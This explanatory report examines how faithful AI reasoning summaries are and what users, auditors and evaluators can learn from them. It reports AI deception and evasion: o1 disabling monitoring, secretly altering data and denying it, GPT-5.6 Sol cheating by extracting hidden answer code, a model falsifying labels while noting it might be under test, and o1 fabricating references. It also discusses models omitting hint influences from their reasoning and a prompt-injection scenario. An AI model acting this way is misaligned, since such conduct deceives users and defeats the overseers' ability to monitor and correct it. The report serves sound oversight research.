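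The best-known test of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured option A. A more worrying one said that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, then gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. If a model chose D without a hint and C after a hint pointing to C, the hint had evidently changed its answer, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

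Most traces didn't mention the hint the model had used. On average, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity.

In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In many traces, they argued for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic's example is a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint.

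A summarizer might condense that trace to "I weighed the evidence on each option and concluded that fish increases the risk." This summary would score well on coverage and support, but it would lead the reader to believe that the evidence had persuaded the model.

Anthropic also tried to make the traces more faithful by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, where it would rely more on its chain of thought. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

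Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment has limits. People don't usually slip answers into their questions, and a multiple-choice quiz is unlike most real work. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without much written reasoning. A model that has to write out its steps might be less able to leave out what influenced it.

### Results for newer models

*Lie to Me* applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The lowest score was about the same as R1's in Anthropic's test. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

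These figures suggest that some newer models are much more forthcoming, but the improvement is hard to measure exactly. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Part of any gap between two studies could therefore come from differences in grading.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the type of hint, so a single faithfulness rate can hide large differences. Across the 12 models, the models acknowledged one type in their traces only 35.5% of the time. The same paper describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 was given 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

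All 12 models were open-weight, so the results don't show how often the current hosted Claude, GPT and Gemini models, whose users get summaries, mention what influenced their answers.

The gap between traces and visible answers, already seen in gpt-oss, is encouraging for summaries. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. A summary that kept more than about a third of those acknowledgements would mention the hint more often than the answer did, so even a rather poor summary could tell users something the answer leaves out.

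### The two-step calculation

For a reader of the summary to learn of a decisive influence, the trace has to mention it and the summary has to keep the mention:

chance that the reader learns of it = chance that the trace mentions it × chance that the summary keeps it

The second chance applies only to traces that contain the mention. With Anthropic's average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an assumed 60% for the summary, the result is:

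25% × 60% = 15%

If a hint changed 100 answers, 25 of the traces would mention it, at the measured rate of 25%. If summaries kept 60% of those mentions, 15 summaries would include the hint, and readers of the other 85 would not learn about it. The 60% is an assumption, because no provider appears to have published such a figure.

| Model and test | Trace mentions the hint (measured) | Reader learns of it if the summary keeps 60% (assumed) | Reader learns of it if the summary keeps every mention |
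|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's hints | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's hints | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, *Lie to Me* | 89.9% | 54% | 89.9% |

A perfect summarizer would still leave three-quarters of the influenced Claude answers unexplained.

The calculation also shows that a reader can conclude little when a summary does not mention a hint. Suppose hints had changed 100 of 200 answers, and summaries mentioned a hint only if it had changed the answer. At Claude 3.7's rate, 15 of the summaries would mention a hint and 185 would not. Hints would have changed 85 of those 185 answers, or 46%. Seeing no mention of a hint would therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a hint changed the answer only from 50% to 46%. A perfect summarizer would lower it only to 43%.

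At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate, the same calculation gives 32% with the assumed summarizer and 9% with a perfect one. A good summarizer therefore helps much more when the trace is faithful.

The formula counts only explicit mentions of the hint, but a careful reader of the raw trace may notice other clues. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model never mentions the hint but suddenly switches from the correct answer to the hinted one without giving a reason. A reader might suspect an outside influence. A summary that hid the sudden switch would remove that clue.

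### Informative without being complete

The usual reply to results like Anthropic's is that a trace can be useful without recording everything that influenced the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, argues that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour but is still worth doing alongside other safeguards.

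This argument concerns monitorability, a less demanding standard than faithfulness. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor that reads the trace needs only enough information to predict the behaviour it is meant to detect. If a coding agent plans over several pages to delete a customer's files, one clear sentence about the deletion may be enough, even if the trace never explains why the agent chose that plan.

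*Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's paper on evaluating chain-of-thought monitoring, uses three kinds of tests. The first measures whether a monitor can spot an outside influence, such as a hint. The second measures whether the monitor can identify steps the model took, such as the theorems it applied. The third measures whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model will falsely claim to have finished a task.

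The paper's score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% of the real cases and cleared 90% of the innocent ones would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged everything would catch every real case but clear no innocent ones, so it would score zero.

OpenAI's researchers found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable on these tests. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

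None of this contradicts Anthropic's result. A model can copy a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but it may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem. Anthropic found lower faithfulness on harder questions, which seems to conflict with this, but the hints let the models answer those questions without solving them.

A more serious objection is that a model may need to write down its steps and still omit the reason it took them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model gave an answer (influence) from questions about what steps it took (process). In the boiler example, suppose the homeowner had pasted in a manufacturer's brochure whose enthusiastic tone led the model to assume a 20% saving in gas. The model might need to write out the arithmetic to reach its answer of six years, but it would have no similar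 need to mention that the brochure had swayed it.

A complete summary would show the homeowner every step of that arithmetic, so they could check the sums and question the 20%. It would not show why the model's answer was optimistic. On hard problems, accurate summaries are therefore better evidence of how a model worked through the problem than of why it favored one conclusion.

### How well models control what they write

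A trace is also more trustworthy if the model can't easily shape it. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of 13 reasoning models on over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to write only in lowercase letters. No leading model followed such instructions in more than 15.4% of its traces, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

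Models' control over their reasoning declined further when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

A model's ability to follow an instruction about lowercase letters is only a rough proxy for its ability to conceal something important. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test. Low control therefore can't replace a direct test of whether a monitor can get the information it needs from the trace. Anthropic's hint results also show that a trace can omit an influence even when nobody told the model to leave it out.

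### Harder problems with less writing

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks became weaker in 2026, because models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

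AISI measured the difficulty of maths problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best of the models tested before it reached about six minutes.

An independent test found a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the task length at which the model succeeds half the time between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The post cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for maths, somewhat below the 40 minutes in the Chinese report. Even 15 minutes would be well above the researchers' own forecast, made with data up to April 2026, that models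 could pass seven minutes by 2028.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, suggests that this is part of a trend. Models that predicted text more accurately after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) were better at reasoning without writing, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Since developers work to improve prediction anyway, progress in general ability tends to make written reasoning less necessary.

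The team also found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In the March results, however, one small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

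Direct tests support this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was less monitorable at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't explain the decrease. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网.

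Traces may still be useful. The maths tests measure what a model can do without writing, so they don't show that the traces it does write are false. In the terms of *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a trace may still be sufficient for reaching the answer, but a reader has less reason to assume that it was necessary. Many tasks also take far longer than 40 minutes, and a model may still need to write out its reasoning for those.

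AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself, but still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave out content in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise says that its findings on Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

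### What follows for summaries

These changes affect the trace before it reaches the summarizer, so better summaries can't reverse them. In an invented example, the deciding influence appears in 80% of one model's traces and the summarizer keeps 60% of those mentions, so readers learn of the influence 48% of the time. If the provider then releases a model with a perfect summarizer but the influence appears in 40% of its traces, readers learn of it only 40% of the time.

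Coverage scores would not reflect the loss and might even improve, because a summarizer has less to leave out when the model writes less. A provider could truthfully report that its summaries had become more complete while its users learned less about why the model answered as it did.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the text omits necessary information, the text is too hard to follow, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. A good summarizer can help with the second problem by making a confusing trace readable, but if information is missing, clear prose may only make the account more convincing.

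The same paper reports some success in training models to write traces that reveal more about their behaviour, which is a different aim from penalizing unwelcome thoughts. The researchers designed the training to avoid changing what the models do, and they also found gains in faithfulness. They say they are unsure how well the gains would survive further training, particularly as models get better at reasoning without writing.

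Published monitoring results may not apply to summaries. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes an indicator for each. Monitoring can fail if even one condition isn't met, and a summary adds another condition for anyone outside the company. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies' products let outsiders check, calls monitoring by OpenAI's customers "structurally limited" because they receive summaries instead of raw traces.

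OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would report both control and monitorability in the system cards for its new leading models. *Monitoring Monitorability* used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and had it read the chain of thought itself. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real cases from the raw trace, and the summary keeps the revealing passage in 60% of those cases (again an assumed figure). The same monitor reading summaries would then catch about 48% of real cases. If it still cleared 90% of innocent cases, its score would fall from 0.72 to 0.43.

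## What can users and outside evaluators do with a summary?

A monitor that reads summaries will miss some of what it would have caught in the raw trace. But most people who read summaries want to know something simpler, such as whether the model understood their question or why the program it wrote keeps crashing, and a summary is enough for some of these purposes.

### Five everyday uses

Users need the least detail from a summary when they only want to follow a model's progress. Someone who has waited ten minutes for a coding agent can tell from the heading "Reading the payment tests" that the agent is working and roughly how far it has got. But if the agent tries the same failed repair four times, the user may see four sensible headings and not notice that it is stuck. In a discussion copied on the site frontpage, the Hacker News user irthomasthomas avoids models with hidden reasoning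 partly for this reason, since a model going round in circles uses up tokens. A rising token count gives some warning, but the count also rises when a problem is hard.

A specific summary can expose a misread question. Suppose a user in London asks for a schedule leading up to an event on 6/7, meaning 6 July, and the summary begins "I counted back from June 7." The user sees at once that the model read the date the American way. Another user asks for suppliers outside the EU but not in Norway, and the summary begins "I filtered the suppliers by location." This doesn't show whether the model excluded Norway, so the user has to check the list.

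Summaries can also help people correct their prompts. AquinasCoder, a Claude user, wrote on Hacker News that they often noticed a missing instruction while reading the model's reasoning. Summaries are less useful for checking that a model is following a long list of instructions, which one Gemini user in a thread started by Ji_LingXuan wanted to do for every response. If the user has set 20 rules and the summary mentions three, the user can't tell from it whether the model followed the other 17.

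When an agent goes wrong, even an incomplete account may point to the cause. In the Claude Code thread, gck1 reported that the thinking text had hinted at every failure they had found so far. They had set up programs to interrupt the agent when certain words appeared, such as "pragmatic", which tended to come before a poor fix. Claude's newer models were already returning summaries by then, so the text gck1 found useful was probably a summary.

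Summaries might not be enough if someone has tampered with the agent. The commenter irthomasthomas worried that an attacker could plant instructions in material the agent reads, and that the agent would follow them while the summary described only the original task. Another commenter had thought of the same attack but had never seen it proven on an American model. A log of the agent's actions is a better place to look for such an attack, because it usually records actions like sending a file to a stranger.

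Auditing a past decision is the most demanding use. Suppose a company's assistant rejects a £70 restaurant bill, and the summary gives the limit as £50 when company policy allows £80. An auditor can spot the mistake and reverse the decision. But suppose a rejected loan applicant suspects that the model used their postcode as a reason to reject them. A summary that doesn't mention the postcode can't rule this out. The raw trace couldn't either, since models often leave out what influenced them. The lender would learn more by running the application again with a different postcode.

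### What Gemini's developers missed

When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in May 2025, developers objected for several reasons besides the loss of a debugging aid. Some valued the raw thoughts because they were blunter than the answers. One contributor to Ji_LingXuan's thread recalled thoughts like "The user is clearly wrong here, but it's better to remain polite". A developer who read that knew to rethink the request, while the answer would only have been polite.

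Another developer used raw thoughts to decide what to keep in a long conversation, so that useful reasoning stayed and failed attempts were removed before they distracted the model. The same developer pointed out that customers could no longer check the number of reasoning tokens on their bill. Someone working in Chinese reported that the thinking often disappeared. Others learned from the raw thoughts, including a user in Ji_LingXuan's thread who had followed Gemini's thoughts while it wrote code.

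Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied in Ji_LingXuan's thread that the change was "purely cosmetic", since Gemini still reasoned with its full thoughts. This addressed fears that the model had got worse, but didn't help people who wanted to read the thoughts. In another reply there, Google accepted that the summaries weren't "providing the depth and nuance you need", especially for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. Google asked which parts of the raw thoughts had been most useful, so that it could improve the summaries.

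A summarizer could address some of these complaints by keeping the model's blunt remarks and listing the assumptions the model made. But most people want only limited detail. Subbarao Kambhampati told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces and would probably understand a summary better. He compared this to a teacher who makes many false starts while solving a problem, then explains the solution in whatever way will help the students. Such an explanation helps students learn the method, but a developer who is debugging needs to see the false starts.

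### The dispute over Claude Code

In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (June 2026), McCanna reported finding a 600-character encrypted signature and no text where the model's reasoning was expected in the session logs that Claude Code saves on the user's computer. The thinking that users can display on screen is a summary. McCanna warned developers to consider this before promising an audit trail, because they can record an agent's inputs, outputs and actions but not its actual reasoning.

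The title is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose documentation describes the text as a summary. McCanna's narrower complaint was that the wording is indirect and easy to miss. Many people on Hacker News already knew the text was a summary, and some preferred that. In the discussion on frontpage, solarkraft liked summaries to be "brief/quick to scan" for daily use but understood why McCanna wanted the original. Another user, _fat_santa, had never found the whole chain of reasoning particularly useful for work.

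Another commenter, stingraycharles, suggested a workaround in which the user turns thinking off and asks Claude to reason step by step in its answer. The user can then read everything the model writes directly. This may suit simple tasks, but the user loses the model's built-in reasoning, which is often what they are paying for.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to McCanna, but Cherny had answered a closely related complaint earlier in the year. A user had published a long analysis arguing that Claude Code was thinking less than before, with a drop of about 67% by late February. Anthropic had also stopped displaying the thinking. Cherny said Anthropic had hidden it because "most people don't look at it", and that skipping the summaries made responses faster. Users could turn them back on. He said that hiding the text didn't affect how much the model thought, but that two other changes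 did. Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to think in February, and had lowered the default effort setting to medium in March.

Those changes could explain why the thinking had become shallower. But noxa, who wrote the analysis, believed that Anthropic had hidden the text so that customers wouldn't notice. Users had no good way to check this without the hidden text. Others in the thread objected for more practical reasons. Wowfunhappy read the thinking to stop Claude when it went in the wrong direction, and offered to give up the summary if Anthropic would show the original, which would also avoid the delay.

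Cherny and Kilpatrick defended their companies' displays by saying that few people read the reasoning, though neither gave a figure. Low readership is a good reason to hide the reasoning by default, but a weaker reason to withhold it from people who ask, since the few who read it may be the ones who find the faults.

### Do readers catch more errors?

No controlled study appears to have tested the summaries that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic shows its users. The closest is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini to summarize DeepSeek-R1's traces. High school graduates were given difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct, earning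 a bonus for each correct judgement.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect, but their figures give this only limited support. People who saw a raw trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw a summary did so slightly less often. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the summary group's advantage was about three judgements and could easily be due to chance.

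There is better evidence that a convincing summary makes people trust an answer more without helping them judge whether it is correct. Participants rated the summary as helpful in 64% of cases. They accepted the answer 77.3% of the time when they found the summary helpful and 25.0% of the time when they didn't, but their judgements were about equally accurate (57.0% and 58.3% correct, respectively). Some may have called a summary helpful because they already agreed with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's conclusion was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. It also found that omissions were the hardest errors for readers to detect, which is a problem for summaries because they necessarily leave out some of the reasoning.

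The tone of displayed thinking can affect trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or none at all. The groups differed significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it.

How much readers already know also matters. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, those shown a raw trace correctly judged 61.7% of answers, while those shown a summary correctly judged 51.8%. These people could follow the working, so they may have lost the most when the summarizer shortened it. However, the groups were small, and participants who had no idea how to solve a problem did about equally well with either format.

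A short explanation can help experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, averaging 189 words, were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed the model 30.4% of the time, while those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed its first suggestion 80.0% of the time.

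Some of that benefit may have come from better diagnoses by GPT-4, since asking it to explain itself step by step also made it slightly more accurate. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanations. GPT-4 wrote those explanations for the radiologists to read, so they were neither raw traces nor summaries of hidden ones.

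The format of an explanation can mislead people about its value. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short explanations from GPT-5 in six formats and planted one error in some of them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations. With a format that set out a plan first, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet this format was the most popular of the six. Each percentage is based on at most 50 judgements, but the result is a reason not to judge summaries by how much users like them, since neat headings may please readers without helping them find mistakes.

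Raw traces would not necessarily serve most readers better than summaries. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's raw traces the hardest to interpret of four kinds of explanation, which included summaries of the same traces. Several participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for faults in a chain of thought, complained that the text was too long and had no summary. They would probably have liked both a summary to help them navigate the text and the full text to check the parts that mattered.

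### What evaluators have been able to read

Outside evaluators look for behaviour that a model may conceal, so an account that makes its reasoning look harmless is of little use to them. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, did not have access to o1's raw chain of thought when it tested the model in 2024. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo used a simple prompting technique to get o1 itself to summarize its reasoning briefly. These summaries were different from the ones shown to ChatGPT users.

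Apollo gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In 5% of cases where o1 believed it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring. In another test, it secretly altered data to suit its own goal 19% of the time. Apollo could observe these actions in the test environment without reading any reasoning, but it needed the summaries to learn why o1 took them. When Apollo questioned o1 about what it had done, it denied the action or invented an explanation 99% of the time. If a summary shows such a model admitting to a hidden plan, that is fairly good evidence of one, but a summary that shows no plan is very weak evidence that there was none.

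Evaluators have since had better access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave several organizations direct access to the chain of thought, because some scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) might be visible only there. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI and Apollo relied heavily on this access to investigate models' motives in their joint study of scheming.

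METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and found no evidence of sandbagging. METR thought the model probably couldn't seriously mislead it without leaving some sign, but called its evidence weak. It also relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. An evaluator can't tell from even the full text of a trace whether the developer trained the model to write it that way.

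METR (2026) again had access to the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version of the model that it calls "railfree". The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure, even with access to its reasoning. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

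METR was more hopeful about OpenAI's safety practices. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. It credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, among other things. But it added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, well beyond reading traces before a release.

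Apollo Research ran into a similar limit in September 2026, when it tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days and had access to visible reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 41–51% of samples included a remark that it might be undergoing a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If a summarizer had left out the remarks about testing, the same results would have looked much more reassuring.

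Less is public about what government institutes can read. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their work out of its system card. The UK institute later found that recent models can leave content out of their reasoning when told to, which suggests that its researchers could read more than summaries for at least some models.

Evaluators can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its tests of DeepSeek's models as having no company involvement, while its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships.

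### Why summaries leave academic studies stuck

Most university researchers have no such partnership and see the same summaries as any other customer. Suppose a team plants hints in its questions to a closed model, finds 100 answers that the hints changed, and sees a mention of the hint in only 15 of the summaries. The team can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left out the rest. All of these combinations would produce the same result:

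| Traces that mention the hint | Mentions that the summarizer keeps | Summaries that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% |

In the top row, the summarizer is perfect and the problem is the model's reasoning. In the bottom row, most traces disclose the hint, so the provider could fix much of the problem by changing the summarizer. A larger sample wouldn't show which row is correct, because it would only measure the 15% more precisely. If the summarizer is also given the user's question, it might mention a hint that the trace left out.

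This limits which models researchers can study. Even OpenAI, when it compared the monitorability of its own models with that of other companies' models, chose outside models that give access to the full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.7 with newer models by then, but those return summaries.

Studies of summaries can still show how much a customer can find out. The 15% figure is what matters to a company deciding whether to rely on summaries to supervise an agent, whatever the cause, but it can't support a claim about how honestly the model reasons.

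### Between a summary and the raw trace

One compromise is to give raw traces to vetted researchers, as OpenAI does with METR and Apollo. Competitors don't see the traces, but the provider decides who gets access, for how long and on what terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public material, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A contract that let the provider remove confidential details but not conclusions would largely fix this.

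Vetted access could also help with audits. If a developer has kept the encrypted reasoning blocks, the provider could in principle decrypt the relevant ones for an independent auditor in a serious dispute, without showing them to the developer.

Providers can also read the traces and report what they find. For o1, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in the reasoning and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In 91 of these, o1 had imagined a policy and withheld information because of it. In 43, o1 had made something up and its reasoning showed signs that it knew. One user asked for academic papers, and o1's reasoning suggested it knew that it couldn't find any, but it supplied references anyway. OpenAI searched for one of them and couldn't find it.

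A one-line warning, "the model may have invented these references", would have helped that user more than a general summary. OpenAI used this monitor for research, but a provider could attach such warnings to answers without revealing any of the trace. But customers would have to trust the monitor, and it isn't clear how many deceptions this one missed. It was 92% accurate on a small test set. If most of its errors there had been false alarms, it should have flagged thousands of the 100,000 responses, which it didn't, so most were probably missed deceptions. The true rate of deception could therefore be higher than 0.17%.

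Providers could also publish tests of how faithful their summaries are. An outside evaluator could draw a random sample of traces and publish the share of decisive claims in the traces that the summaries kept. The traces could stay private.

This would help the university team interpret its 15%. If it knew that the summarizer kept 60% of such mentions, it could estimate that 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25%, of the traces contained one. But the team would need the rate for mentions of hints specifically. A summarizer might keep 90% of a model's calculations and only 20% of its remarks about hints, in which case the true share would be 75%. Providers would need to publish separate figures for things like doubts, abandoned approaches and outside influences, and to repeat the tests whenever they changed the summarizer.

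## How much does a summary give away to rivals?

A summary that kept more of a model's doubts and decisive steps would be more useful to users and evaluators, but it might also be more useful to a competitor that trained its own model on thousands of such summaries. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. How well a summary protects that advantage depends on how much another model can learn from it.

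### Why working teaches more than an answer

In the simplest form of distillation, a "student" model learns to write the same responses as a "teacher" model. If a response contains only the answer, the student has to learn to produce it without intermediate steps, which language models do badly on hard problems. A raw trace includes those steps, and they may be small enough for a weaker model to follow.

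From the answer to the snail problem, "day 8", a student model can learn one fact about one well. The trace also contains a method that works for wells of other depths, which is to treat the last day separately. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls chain-of-thought output "a prime target" for unauthorized distillation.

A summary can fall almost anywhere between the two. The snail summary gives the whole method in two sentences, while GPT-5.4 mini's summary for the vector problem lists four steps without showing the work for any of them.

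Zhang and colleagues measured the difference using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its raw traces are available for comparison. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different versions of R1's output, including their own imitations of OpenAI's summaries. They then tested the students on competition-level maths problems from MATH500 and on maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEEBench, which is based on an Indian entrance exam.

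| What the student learned from (teacher: R1) | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 44.0% | 61.0% | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 45.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% | 24.0% |
| Raw traces and answers | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |

Adding summaries to the answers made the training text only slightly more useful. All four scores rose by 1 to 2.4 points, which is 11% to 18% of the gap between training on answers alone and training on raw traces.

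Training can also make a model worse. Qwen was already good at MATH500, possibly because its developers had optimized it for that kind of problem, and learning to imitate R1's answers lowered its score by ten points.

### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports a similar comparison for coding and defensive security work. Some student models learned from exact reasoning traces and others from high-level summaries. The technology blogger O'Shei (2026) writes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students with exact traces did better, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

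O'Shei doesn't give the size of the gap. Hiding traces would be a minor protection if the gap was two points and a major one if it was thirty. It also matters how detailed the "high-level" summaries were, because a student model would learn far less from a list of topics than from a summary that included every intermediate result.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, because it supports the company's decision to withhold traces from paying customers. The company presents this as a safety issue, since a student could learn the teacher's skill at attacking computer systems without its safeguards. The direction of the result is still believable, because Zhang and colleagues, university researchers with no commercial model to protect, also found that exact traces taught students more than summaries did.

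### What a rival can rebuild

A competitor can turn summaries into plausible full traces and train on those instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write such traces from questions, answers and summaries, then trained the student models on them. This time the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, whose real traces are hidden.

| What the student learned from (teacher: GPT-5.4 mini) | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
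|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Traces rebuilt without summaries | 47.2% | 71.8% | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| Traces rebuilt with summaries | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |

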